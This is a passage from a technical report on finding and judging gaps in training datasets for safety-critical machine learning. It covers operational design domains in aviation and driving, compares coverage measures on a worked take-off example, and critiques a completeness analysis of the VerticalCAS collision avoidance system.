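How a policy gets into a state also seems to matter. Gao and colleagues pushed the car off its line at junctions and trained the policy on the way back. The policy then recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a policy trained equally long without the new data. But it did no better on any benchmark at turns it drove by itself, and on one it lost 17 percentage points. This comparison rests on a single control run, but Zhong and colleagues found something similar. Retraining SimLingo only on samples from after the expert took over raised its success rate from 67.3 to 68.0 per cent, while including the two seconds before failures raised it to 73.5 per cent. Both results suggest collecting states from before a failure as well as after it.

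The expert's actions in those states also need checking. A driving program widely used as the expert in simulation reacts to danger mainly by braking along its planned route. When Zhong and colleagues simulated its plans starting shortly before collisions, about 30 per cent still led to a crash. The same program succeeds on 92 per cent of routes in a standard benchmark, so a good record in ordinary driving does not show that an expert's actions are right in states it normally avoids.

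### Systems with two stable regimes

Some systems have two stable regimes and spend almost no time between them. When a wing meets the airflow at a small angle, the air follows its upper surface. Above a critical angle, the flow separates, lift drops and the wing stalls. On some wings, the flow reattaches only at an angle smaller than the critical one, an effect called *hysteresis*. Between those two angles, either regime can persist, so the angle alone does not determine the lift.

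Airline crews avoid stalls, so data from ordinary flights cover only unstalled flight, and more of the same data will not describe a stall. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) explains this in terms of *basins of attraction*. A regime's basin is the set of starting states from which the system settles into that regime. Trajectories in different basins have different long-run statistics, so a model trained on one basin has to extrapolate to the others. If a system has only one regime, short recordings can be enough, even if its motion is chaotic.

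Transitions between regimes are even rarer. Suppose a fleet has ten stalls in 100,000 flight hours, each transition takes half a second, and the recorders store one value per second. About five of the 360 million records would fall within a transition. Another 100,000 hours would add about five more. Test pilots who deliberately stall an aircraft with fast recorders running could collect hundreds of such records in a day.

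A model's predictions across the jump depend on its form. *Implicit Behavioral Cloning* (Florence, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) shows that an ordinary neural network trained by regression fits a continuous function, so its predictions pass through every value between the samples on either side of the jump. For the wing, it predicts intermediate lifts at which neither regime is stable. The paper compares such networks with *implicit* models, which can jump because they score candidate outputs and return the one with the best score.

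In one test, a moving point had to switch abruptly to a second goal once it came near the first. With 2,000 demonstrations, implicit policies succeeded 95 per cent of the time in up to 16 dimensions, while regression policies did so only in up to 8. But a policy that learns a sharp jump can still put it in the wrong place, because the data only place the jump somewhere between the nearest samples on each side.

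### When the surroundings change

A region can be correctly empty when developers collect their data, then fill up later as the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which are missing from many datasets for detecting road users. A detector trained on these datasets will generally class a scooter rider as a pedestrian, and a system that relies on this label could badly misjudge where the rider will be. In two seconds, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers about 3 metres, while a scooter at 25 km/h covers about 14.

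Seasons also change the inputs, but they repeat, so a full year of recording captures most of their effect. A new kind of vehicle is absent from all older recordings, however many years they cover. Sensor ageing changes the inputs more slowly. As a lens clouds over, the same scene produces a different picture, and the inputs move away from the training data.

New equipment can produce combinations of sensor readings that were rare before. Some aircraft carry infrared cameras that help crews find the approach lights in poor visibility. These cameras detect the heat of incandescent lamps, but LEDs give off far less infrared. After an airport switches to LEDs, the lights can be bright in an ordinary camera image and missing from the infrared one. Data from the years of incandescent lamps would include very few such cases for training a model that combines the two images.

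Operators can also change the system itself. In *FeaXDrive2*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the scenes and a driving model's planned paths fixed and changed only the vehicle's dimensions. A Pacifica minivan's body touched something in 1.6 per cent of cases, and a larger vehicle's did in 3.0 per cent. Some paths that were safe for the minivan therefore led to collisions for the larger vehicle.

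A similar problem arises if the data on the careful driver come only from summer. On ice, where a car may brake at only 1 m/s², stopping from 20 m/s takes 200 metres. The data contain many 67-metre gaps at that speed, all of them safe on the summer roads where she drove.

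## Gaps left by the operational design domain and by limits on data collection

People also leave parts of the input space empty by choice. Engineers specify the conditions in which a system is meant to work, and developers collect data to match, as far as law, money and safety allow. If the specification is wrong, the dataset usually has the same fault.

### From a whole aircraft to one model

Aviation engineers start with the operational domain of the whole product. They allocate all or part of it to each subsystem, then to the machine learning constituent inside the subsystem, and finally to the model. Each level's allocation is its operational design domain (ODD). Kaakai and colleagues explain that a model's ODD can match the product's domain, be smaller to keep the design feasible, or be larger to make the model more robust.

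The parameters that define a system's domain can differ from those in the ODD of one of its constituents. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* describes an experimental collision avoidance system whose domain covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. The constituent that recommends climbs and descents needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, so its ODD omits absolute altitude and lists differences of up to 10,000 feet either way. Two aircraft that approach each other vertically at 5,000 feet per minute each, the highest rate in the ODD, close that distance in 60 seconds, the longest warning time it lists. A dataset with no flights above 40,000 feet would leave a gap in the system's domain but not in the constituent's ODD.

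This ODD lists a separate range for each parameter, so it cannot express a condition that involves two parameters together. It therefore includes an altitude difference of 10,000 feet with five seconds to go, although the aircraft can close only 833 feet in that time. On a plot of altitude difference against time, the ranges form a rectangle, and in half of it the aircraft cannot meet. The system has to stay silent in those encounters, but a developer who samples the ranges evenly takes half of the samples from that region.

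The table also sets the pilot's reaction time to zero, as earlier research had done. No pilot reacts that fast, so every real encounter lies outside this ODD. Designers of collision avoidance systems commonly allow about five seconds for the pilot to react. An aircraft that climbs at 2,000 feet per minute but starts five seconds late is about 170 feet lower than it would be in the data.

### The take-off envelope

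Kaakai and colleagues illustrate allocation with a hypothetical *flight envelope*, the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. They give speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the speed of sound. One constituent handles only take-off, and its ODD runs from Mach 0 to 0.4 and from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because they lack data, the engineers restrict the constituent's model to altitudes of 0 feet and above, which excludes 8 per cent of the ODD's altitude range.

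The number of take-offs in that strip depends on how altitude is defined. If it means height above sea level, the strip contains few airports, though it includes Amsterdam Schiphol, at 11 feet below sea level. Flight envelopes usually use pressure altitude, the reading of an altimeter set to the standard sea-level pressure. When the sea-level pressure is 1,030 hPa, a runway at sea level has a pressure altitude of about −450 feet. A model whose altitude range starts at zero would then be unavailable at every coastal airport in the area.

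The speed limit could also be too low. Mach 0.4 is about 265 knots at sea level, and heavy cargo aircraft can exceed it during take-off. If the designers meant to exclude these aircraft, operators need to know that speeds between Mach 0.4 and 0.5 are outside the ODD. Otherwise, a requirement is missing, and the ODD "as operated" extends to Mach 0.5. A dataset could then fill the specified ODD and pass a coverage check against it without including a single take-off in that range. Engineers would discover the omission only through testing, a review of the ODD or service records.

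### What a data point reveals about the domain

Kaakai and colleagues sort data points by their position relative to an ODD. The table below lists their examples for the model's ODD, with a last column added for this report.

| Category | Meaning | Example | What it says about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Correct data inside the ODD | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet | If such points are missing, coverage is incomplete |
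| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet | Ordinary recordings rarely reach the boundary |
| Feasible corner case | A corner of the ODD, within the intended function | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet | The model must work here, but recordings are rarer still |
| Infeasible corner case | An extreme combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists | The region can stay empty while that remains true |
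| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet | The ODD may be too small |
| Inlier | Wrong data that an error has put inside the ODD | The same point, scaled to 2,000 feet by mistake | An empty region can look sampled |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but outside if it had another parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in warmer air | The missing parameter hides a gap |

The definition of a corner case requires at least one parameter at its limit, but all the examples have two at their limits, which separates them from edge cases. A continuous measurement almost never equals its limit exactly, so an engineer who wants either kind of case in a test set has to accept values within a tolerance of the limit and usually has to produce the cases on purpose.

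A point's category depends on which operational design domain (ODD) you compare it with. For example, Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet is an outlier relative to the model's ODD but a feasible corner case relative to the constituent's.

### When the domain lacks a parameter

The novelty example leaves out air temperature. Suppose all recorded take-offs at 14,000 feet were at the standard temperature for that altitude, −13 °C, and the ODD lists only Mach number and altitude. At 15 °C the air is about 10 per cent thinner, so the run is about 22 per cent longer by the inverse-square rule from the take-off model. An aircraft at Mach 0.3 appears at the same point on the plot at either temperature, so the region looks sampled even though the data include no warm days. If temperature is not an input to the model either, adding warm days to the data would only teach it an average across the two temperatures.

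In the example from Kaakai and colleagues, the model responds to Mach 0.3 in warm air the way it should respond to Mach 0.225. Temperature alone could not cause so large a shift, because the speed of sound grows with the square root of absolute temperature and the air would have to be at about 190 °C. The numbers are only illustrative.

A missing parameter can also make the ODD too small. A cargo aircraft's take-off at Mach 0.45 might be an outlier only because the ODD leaves out aircraft weight.

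Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, doubt that a better list of parameters would solve the problem. A neural network works on arrays of numbers, so the conditions that people find difficult, such as fog or rain, may not be the ones that make it fail. They show a picture of street art on a building, which a widely used detector labelled as a bus. They argue that testing against the human description produces false confidence, and that developers should instead probe the trained model to find out where it works. This is a position paper without an experiment, and they say they are unsure how feasible the probing is. Their picture does support the narrower point that a dataset could fully cover a driving system's ODD and still contain no murals, because few people would think to list murals in the ODD.

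### One approach path, one band of pictures

Operating procedures can concentrate data in a small part of an ODD. Airliners normally descend to a runway at an angle of 3 degrees, which puts them about 318 feet above the touchdown point for each nautical mile left to fly. Pictures that a camera takes 3 nautical miles out therefore cluster near 955 feet. If crews stay within 0.35 degrees of the path, the pictures at that distance come from heights between about 845 and 1,065 feet. One nautical mile out, the band of heights is only about 75 feet deep. On a plot of distances up to 3 nautical miles against heights up to 1,500 feet, the whole band covers about 7 per cent of the area.

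In an *unstable approach*, the aircraft is close to the ground and either well off the path or at the wrong speed. Airlines tell their crews to break off such an approach and climb away, but some crews continue to land. Too much speed doesn't show in a single picture, but being too high or too low changes the shape of the runway. Seen from 3 nautical miles before its near end, on the normal path, a runway 3,000 metres long takes up about 1.05 degrees of the view from its near end to its far end. If the aircraft is too high, on a 5-degree path, the runway looks two-thirds taller, at 1.75 degrees. If it is too low, on a 1.5-degree path, the runway looks half as tall, at 0.53 degrees. The width of the near end barely changes in either case. A crew correcting a late turn may also bank by 25 degrees, which tilts the whole picture.

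Developers can avoid this concentration by generating images. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) found no open datasets of aerial images for landing, so they published *LARD*, which contains mostly synthetic images of runways and some hand-labelled footage of real landings, along with the software that generates the synthetic images. The software can place its camera far from the usual path, so the ODD that the developers chose sets the limits of the synthetic data. If the real footage shows normal landings, it can test a detector only in the narrow band.

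*LARD 2.0* (2026) describes the positions in its ODD as a cone around the approach path. It tightens the cone used for the original dataset, divides it into segments, and labels pictures "In ODD" or "Extended ODD". Tightening a cone can improve a dataset's coverage of its ODD without any new pictures. The labels partly address this problem by letting a developer measure a detector's performance in the extended part separately.

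### Few places, separate clusters

Some airports require a different path. At London City, aircraft descend at 5.5 degrees, so they are at about 1,755 feet 3 nautical miles out. Pictures taken there form a cluster 700 feet above the main band, and few landings anywhere fall in between.

Restrictions on where and when developers can record data produce such clusters even if the conditions in operation are not clustered. Suppose the developer of the take-off model may record at only two airports, one on the coast in winter, at 0 °C, and one at 5,000 feet in summer, at 30 °C. By the density rule, the take-off run is about 1,350 metres on the coast and 2,400 at the high airport. A model that attributes the whole difference to elevation fits both clusters, and so does one that attributes it all to heat. For a 30 °C day on the coast, the first model predicts 1,350 metres and the second 2,400, while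 the rule gives 1,660. More flights at the same airports in the same seasons would not separate the effects of elevation and heat, but a few summer flights on the coast would. If the developer had flown a different type of aircraft at each airport, aircraft type could also explain the difference.

The law often restricts a product more while its developer is collecting data than after it enters service. An authority may let a developer fly an experimental aircraft only over a designated test range, by day and in good visibility. Those conditions lapse once the authority approves the aircraft, so the first customers can fly it in places and conditions that are missing from the data. By contrast, a night curfew to limit noise stops airlines as well as test crews, so while it lasts, aircraft in service will almost never fly in the conditions it kept out of the data.

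Cost limits how many of the gaps between clusters a developer can fill. Ten airports, four seasons and five aircraft types make 200 combinations. If each test campaign covers one combination, a developer who can pay for 12 campaigns samples 6 per cent of the combinations.

Some data are too dangerous for crews to record. For example, nobody would fly two crewed airliners towards each other with 100 feet between them to see how a collision avoidance system responds. For cases that are "too hazardous to capture in the real world", *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* calls for developers to add simulated data. Those samples fill the gap on a plot, but they contain the simulator's assumptions, which nobody can check directly where no real data exist.

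### Domains derived from the data

So far the engineer has written the ODD first and collected data to match. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order and calculate the ODD from existing records. They place a bell-shaped function αᵢ on each recorded state, equal to 1 at the record and falling towards 0 with distance. The score of any point x is then

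α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

If two records each contribute 0.6 at a point, that point scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The typical distance between neighbouring records sets the width of the bells, and isolated records get narrower ones. If engineers know of states that must stay outside the domain, the method shrinks the bells that contribute most to those states' scores until the scores fall below a chosen limit.

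A point belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, Christensen and colleagues score held-back records and choose a value that excludes at most a given share of future valid inputs. For a share of 10 per cent and 999 held-back records, the threshold is the 100th-lowest score. This guarantee covers only inputs that arise in the same way as the records, so it misses the same regions as a test set drawn from them.

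They first tested the method on artificial regions with known boundaries and compared it with the *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the records. For a region made of two separate discs, the overlap with the true region (intersection divided by union) was 0.855 for the method and 0.488 for the hull, which scored lower because it also fills the gap between the discs. But in a five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method wrongly classified 86 per cent of the points outside the true region as inside it. Useful thresholds in that test were very close to 1.

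The aviation test used the vertical and horizontal parts of a collision avoidance system, with 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively from earlier experiments. Over 99 per cent of the test points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted at most 63 per cent of the points inside the vertical part's ODD and 66 per cent of those inside the horizontal part's. With the threshold set to exclude 10 per cent of valid records, these shares fell to 59 and 46 per cent. Christensen and colleagues explain that large parts of the known ODD contain no recorded states.

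Even these shares probably overstate how much of the ODD the method recovers. Half of the test points lay close to recorded states, and the other half were drawn uniformly from slightly enlarged ranges. Extending each range by 10 per cent at both ends reproduces the reported share of vertical test points inside the ODD. If the ranges were enlarged that way, about 63 per cent of the vertical test points inside the ODD were close to recorded states, and the method could have reached its best vertical result while accepting almost none of the others.

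The main objection is that the method turns a gap in data collection into a declared boundary. In another test, Christensen and colleagues removed all states in which the aircraft were within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most 8 seconds from their closest approach. The hull still accepted 55 per cent of points in that region. The new method accepted 4.2 per cent, or 0.55 per cent when it was also given the removed states as examples to exclude. It clearly succeeded in tracing the gap in the data, but pilots most need the system in these encounters, and flight recordings would lack them. A developer who used the derived ODD as the specification would rule them out of scope.

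A parameter that never varies in the data causes the opposite error. The other aircraft's vertical rate is zero in every record for the vertical part, so the method drops it. An encounter with an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute would therefore get the same score as one with an aircraft in level flight. The tabular ODD described earlier lists vertical rates of up to 5,000 feet per minute for the other aircraft; without that parameter, a climbing aircraft is a novelty.

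Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the derived ODD leaves out valid conditions missing from the data and includes unsafe ones that are present. They propose using this ODD as one piece of evidence alongside expert judgement. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, which has four of the same authors, advises developers to search datasets for parameters they have overlooked, but advises against simply generating an ODD from the data. It also finds the second issue of EASA's guidance unclear on whether developers may specify an ODD from collected data. EASA has since opened a ten-week consultation on a proposed third issue.

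The objection is much weaker when someone has described the larger domain independently. In the take-off example, the engineers also cut the model's ODD to fit their data, but the constituent's ODD still extends down to −1,300 feet, so there is still a record that something else must handle the region they removed. A derived ODD can help in the same way, because any region inside the written ODD but outside the derived one may be a gap in the data. If an older system has no written ODD, engineers cannot tell from the derived one whether a limit was intended by the designers or reflects a condition that nobody recorded.

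## Finding the gaps in a dataset and separating out the impossible ones

An engineer who has a written ODD can search a dataset for gaps by calculation. The available measures give very different answers for the same data, and some cannot detect a gap in the middle of it. A gap may also lie where no input can occur, so she needs a way to exclude such regions.

### Seven measures of one hollow dataset

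Suppose a developer simulates take-offs at five airfield elevations (0, 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 feet), five temperatures (−10, 0, 10, 20 and 30 °C) and five aircraft weights (50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 tonnes). Simulating every combination would take 125 runs. To save time, she runs only the 98 combinations in which at least one input has its lowest or highest value. The other 27 combinations, which include many ordinary take-offs, are missing. If we plot the samples in three dimensions, with neighbouring values one step apart, they lie on the surface of a cube four steps wide, with nothing inside.

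| Measure | Result for the hollow dataset | Gaps it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range of each input | All 15 values occur (100%) | Any missing combination |
| Pairwise combinations | All 75 pairs of values occur (100%) | Gaps that involve three or more inputs |
| Bins over all combinations | 98 of 125 bins hold a sample (78.4%) | Gaps smaller than a bin |
| Convex hull | The whole cube (100%) | Any hole inside the outermost samples |
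| Union of spheres | Finds the hole if the radius is between 0.71 and 2 steps | Gaps that large spheres bridge |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Greatest at the centre, at 2 steps | Gaps that contain a stray sample |
| Kernel density | Finds the hole only if the bells are narrow | Gaps that wide bells fill in |

A pairwise coverage check misses the hole because each pair of values in it appears elsewhere in the data, and only the combination of all three is missing. For example, an elevation of 5,000 feet and a temperature of 10 °C occur together in the runs at 50 and 70 tonnes. Plots of any two inputs look full for the same reason.

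Binning reveals the hole and also lists the 27 missing combinations, but only because the bins are small enough. If the developer divided each input into two intervals instead of five, each of the eight bins would contain a corner of the cube, and coverage would be 100 per cent. Merging bins into equal groups can raise coverage but never lower it, so a coverage figure means little without the bin sizes.

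The convex hull depends only on the outermost samples. Samples at the eight corners of the cube make the hull fill it, so the developer could delete the other 90 without changing the hull.

For the union of spheres, she draws a sphere around each sample and counts everything inside a sphere as covered. The centre of the cube is 2 steps from the nearest sample, so a radius above 2 hides the hole. In the middle of four neighbouring samples on a face, the nearest sample is 0.71 steps away, so a radius below 0.71 produces gaps all over the surface. Between these values, the hole appears, but its size depends on the radius. Stefani and colleagues, summarising earlier work, add that this measure can exceed 100 per cent. Ninety-eight spheres with a radius of one step have a total volume of about 410 cubic steps, compared with 64 for the cube, because the total counts overlaps more than once and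 includes the parts of spheres outside the cube.

Nearest-neighbour distance needs no radius, but it is sensitive to individual samples. A single sample at the centre, perhaps a mistyped record, reduces the greatest distance from 2 steps to about 1.3. The measure also requires a common scale for the inputs. The example arbitrarily treats 10 °C, 5 tonnes and 2,500 feet as equal distances.

*Kernel density estimation* places a bell-shaped curve on every sample and adds the curves up. If the curves have a standard deviation of half a step, the total at the centre is about 1/450 of the total at a corner of the cube. If the standard deviation is one step, the total at the centre is about 90 per cent of the total at a corner, and the hole is barely visible in the estimate.

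### How the numbers grow with more inputs

Binning quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. With five bins per input, three inputs give 125 combinations, ten give 9.8 million and twenty give 95 trillion. Hulls and distances also become less useful. A hull needs a sample at every corner to fill a box, and a box with 20 inputs has over a million corners. For two random points with 100 independent inputs, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the distance averages about 4.1 with a standard deviation of only 0.24, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart.

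The number of pairs of values grows much more slowly, from 75 for three inputs to 1,125 for ten and 4,750 for twenty. One test also covers many pairs. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues) uses ten properties, such as time of day, road surface and contrast with the background, to describe a child crossing in front of a car. The properties have 11,520 combinations, but a standard tool covered all 321 valid pairs with 21 tests. Twenty-one random tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and even 50 missed about three.

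The argument for testing pairs comes from studies of conventional software, in which most faults involved only one or two inputs. It is unclear whether this holds for neural networks, where each output can depend on all the inputs together. The 21 tests include only 0.2 per cent of the valid combinations, so a developer who relies on them is assuming that interactions of three or more properties rarely matter. Covering all combinations of three values would have taken 73 tests.

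Gladisch and colleagues also measured the Cityscapes street scenes, using the presence or absence of 34 labelled classes as the inputs. The training pictures covered 89.8 per cent of the 2,244 pairwise combinations, and the validation pictures covered 82.9 per cent. Much of the training shortfall is weak evidence of missing street scenes, because three labels never change in the training set. One of them is the label for the camera car itself, which is visible in every picture. If a label never changes, at least two of its four combinations with any other label must be missing. The three constant labels therefore account for at least 195 of the roughly 229 combinations missing from the training set. The validation set also contains no tunnels, which a driving system could encounter.

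Choosing new data to fill gaps in coverage can lead developers to look for samples that hardly exist. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, use a version of pairwise coverage that works with combinations of any chosen number of inputs. Software can search for the new sample that would fill the most empty combinations, but in their example it might suggest a sunny scene with snow and a rainbow. They therefore advise developers to filter the suggestions by how likely each one is in real life and how hard it would be to obtain.

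Physical rules can do some of this filtering beforehand. Gladisch and colleagues, only as an illustration, added the rule that a wet or icy road always reflects light. It removed 2,304 of the 11,520 combinations but just two of the 323 pairs, because each excluded pair appears in a separate combination for every way of setting the other eight properties.

### How many samples a combination needs

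One sample in a bin is a low bar. de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, require n samples of each combination of a scenario category C, such as another car cutting in, and a tag L, such as a truck being present. If N(L, C) is the number of recorded scenarios with that combination, coverage is

Coverage(n) = (1 / (n × number of tags × number of categories)) × Σ min(n, N(L, C))

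where the sum runs over all combinations. The minimum keeps a surplus in one combination from making up for a shortage in another. If n is 10 and two combinations have 1,000 and 4 samples, coverage is (10 + 4)/20, or 70 per cent. Counting only combinations that reach 10 would give 50 per cent.

They took more than 200,000 scenarios from drone recordings of German motorways and sorted them by 10 categories and 18 tags. Coverage was 100 per cent for n = 10 and fell for larger n. But none of the tags describes weather or light, so coverage could be 100 per cent even if all the recordings came from sunny days.

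de Gelder and colleagues separately measure whether the categories account for everything in the recordings. About 75 per cent of the recorded moments belonged to at least one scenario. Adding a category for driving with no vehicle ahead would raise this to 100 per cent without any new data. A high score of this kind means that the engineers have a name for everything they recorded, but the recordings may still miss large parts of the ODD.

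### What happened when EASA's contractors tried such methods

EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) is the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis tried many of these methods. Its opinions are the contractors' and do not bind EASA.

They began with *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions in which data vary most and lets an engineer plot many inputs in two dimensions. Their test data came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. They expected an even cloud of points because they believed the dataset was complete, but the plot showed vertical lines with clear gaps between them. They later noticed that most inputs take few distinct values, for example 12 for each aircraft's speed and 39 for the distance between the aircraft, and concluded that this probably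 explains the gaps.

The units may have contributed. Distance has a standard deviation of about 44,900 feet, and the next largest is 389, for a speed in feet per second. Unless the contractors rescaled the inputs, distance accounts for more than 99.9 per cent of the total variance of the six physical inputs. The plot's main axis would then be almost entirely distance, and the gaps along it would be the gaps between the 39 distances.

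The dataset contains every combination of its listed values, since its 94,404,960 samples equal 10 × 12 × 12 × 41 × 39 × 41. Yet when the contractors sorted the samples by distance, they found none between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. They attributed this to their choice of distance classes, but the gap is real because even a complete grid has space between its values. The gap is harmless if a model only has to reproduce a lookup table at the table's grid points. But two aircraft closing at 1,000 feet per second spend a second in that interval, and a model used to advise them there has to interpolate.

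A search for *maximal uncovered patterns* was more useful. A pattern fixes some properties of a sample and leaves the others open. If a dataset has too few women speakers, the search reports that pattern and skips the narrower ones it includes, such as women pilots with a French accent. In air traffic radio recordings, it found that the scarcest combinations of gender and accent were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. On the hollow dataset, it would report the 27 missing combinations one by one, because every pair of values occurs.

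Two other methods gave conflicting evidence about photographs of aircraft damage. There were only 37 pictures of lightning strikes, and their samples were widely scattered in a plot of the principal components. When the contractors generated 20 altered versions of each sample and plotted the data again, the lightning region filled in, which they took as a sign that the data was more complete. But they also measured the pictures' entropy, a rough indicator of how much information an image contains, and concluded that the altered versions only spread the existing information around. The second conclusion is more convincing because the altered versions added no new lightning strikes.

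In one trial, the contractors compared two identical copies of a small set of voice commands, using a measure that should score 1 for identical data. It scored 0.85, then 0.88 and then 0.66, apparently because the software that turned speech into numbers produced different numbers each time. An engineer can catch such failures by first testing a measure on data whose correct score she already knows.

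EASA's contractors found no method that could establish on its own whether a dataset was complete. They advise developers never to rely on just one, and to combine checks made before training with checks on the trained model.

### The VerticalCAS study, step by step

Stefani and colleagues combine bins with physical reasoning to show that a dataset is complete, as EASA expects in its guidance. They demonstrate their method on VerticalCAS, the experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend. Their strict criterion requires at least one sample in every combination of bins that remains after the impossible ones are removed.

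Stefani and colleagues start with a *dependency analysis*, which separates physical links between inputs from merely statistical ones. Under their strict criterion, engineers can use a statistical link to remove unlikely combinations only if the certification authority agrees. For VerticalCAS, they identified two links that follow from the aircraft's motion. With little time left, only another aircraft at a similar altitude can become a threat. Whether the two aircraft are getting closer vertically depends on which is higher and which way they are moving.

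The next step turns these links into constraints. A conflict means that the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically at their closest approach. The study assumes that the other aircraft flies level and that the system's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. In a time τ, the vertical gap can therefore shrink by at most 3,200 × τ feet, with τ in minutes. A conflict is possible only if the gap is now no more than 100 feet plus that amount. Since the ODD ends at 1,500 feet, the bound is

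h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

Ten seconds before the closest approach, the bound is 100 + 533, or 633 feet. It reaches the full 1,500 feet at about 26 seconds, when 3,200 × τ equals 1,400. The second constraint removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, for example when the system's own aircraft is below the other one and descending.

They then divide the inputs into bins.

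| Input | Range | Bins in full | Bins in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 possible advisories | 9 | 1 |
| All combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

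The constraints cut the 192,000 combinations to 76,416. Counting by bin centres reproduces this figure exactly. In that count, the altitude bound removes 39,168 combinations, about a fifth of the total, and the rule about aircraft moving apart removes half of the rest. That half is also 76,416 combinations, about two-thirds of all those removed.

Finally, they count how many combinations the data cover. The last row below follows by subtraction.

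| Part of the input space | Combinations | With data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| Kept | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |
| Removed | 115,584 | 4,454 | 3.85% |

The 1.97 million rows of data fall into only 6,455 combinations, an average of about 305 rows each. Stefani and colleagues had recorded the data for other purposes and expected low coverage. Applying the constraints lowered coverage further because the combinations removed were better covered than the rest. But the constraints also cut the number of combinations without data from 185,545 to 74,415. The method's main product is the list of these empty combinations, which developers can turn into new simulated encounters.

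### Harmless encounters are still encounters

The removed combinations are physically possible, since an aircraft can have any of the listed vertical rates at any of the relative altitudes with any amount of time left. Stefani and colleagues removed these combinations because they judged them *non-critical*, meaning that no conflict would follow. Of the 6,455 combinations observed in the data, 4,454 (69 per cent) are among those removed.

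Some of them are routine. At the usual vertical separation of 1,000 feet, for example, an encounter lies above the altitude bound for its last 17 seconds, so the method leaves those seconds out. In service, the model would constantly receive such inputs and should give no advice on them. A dataset could cover all 76,416 remaining combinations without testing whether the model gives no advice on the excluded inputs.

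The possible effects of a false alert depend on which constraint removed the combination. The altitude bound accounts for any manoeuvre by the system's own aircraft, including one caused by a false alert. If the other aircraft really is level, even a wrong advisory cannot bring the two within 100 feet at their closest approach. The advisory can still break the 1,000-foot separation or send the system's own aircraft towards a third one.

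The rule about aircraft moving apart gives no such protection, because it depends only on the aircraft's current motion. Suppose the system's own aircraft is 300 feet below the other one and descending at 500 feet per minute, with 20 seconds left. If nobody intervenes, the gap grows to about 467 feet. But if the model wrongly outputs a climb instruction, the crew may start climbing at 1,500 feet per minute after five seconds. By then the gap is about 342 feet, and the aircraft gains 375 feet in the remaining 15 seconds, which puts it 33 feet above the other aircraft. The error creates the conflict, and nobody using the method has to test this combination any more.

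The same rule also removes some conflicts that would occur without any error. If the aircraft are 15 feet apart and separating at 100 feet per minute with 10 seconds left, they will pass about 32 feet apart, well within the 100-foot threshold. Judging by bin centres, about 470 of the removed combinations end in a conflict if both aircraft keep their vertical rates. These are only 0.4 per cent of the removed combinations, but they contradict Stefani and colleagues' claim that the reduction preserves every safety-relevant combination. Removing only the diverging encounters that end more than 100 feet apart would fix this fault.

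Stefani and colleagues say that engineers can test non-critical combinations more sparsely instead of dropping them. Removing combinations completely is appropriate only when they cannot occur. For VerticalCAS, sparser testing would be the better choice, with a separate test set in which any advisory counts as an error.

### What one bin for an input hides

Treating the other aircraft's vertical rate and the previous advisory as one bin each removed far more combinations than the two constraints did. Each of the 192,000 combinations represents 288 (32 × 9) of the original ones, so a single sample in any of those 288 counts as covering them all.

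The study's altitude bound depends on the first of these simplifications. Suppose the other aircraft is 900 feet above with 10 seconds left. The bound at that time is 633 feet, so this encounter falls in the removed part. But if the other aircraft descends at 3,000 feet per minute and the system's own aircraft climbs at 2,400, both within the listed ranges, they cover 500 and 400 feet in those 10 seconds and meet. Stefani and colleagues note that when both aircraft can manoeuvre, engineers should use the sum of their maximum rates. The bound at 10 seconds is then about 1,167 feet, and it reaches the full range at about 13 seconds instead of 26.

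Their recorded encounters contain only level intruders, so a count with 32 bins for the intruder's vertical rate would have left most of those bins empty. With one bin, the count doesn't list the gap. Christensen and colleagues' method dropped the same parameter when it derived an ODD from data.

Stefani and colleagues left out the previous advisory because it does not describe the geometry of the encounter. But the system uses the previous advisory to avoid changing its advice from one moment to the next, so the right advice can differ between two encounters with identical geometry. For example, one crew may already be climbing on the system's instructions while the other has had no advisory. If developers use a separate network for each previous advisory, a dataset could fill every bin in the study and still leave eight of the nine networks untested.

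An engineer can check such a simplification by temporarily restoring the bins. Similarly, Stefani and colleagues recommend refining merged parameters for a while to see whether new safety-critical behaviour appears.

### What a covered bin proves

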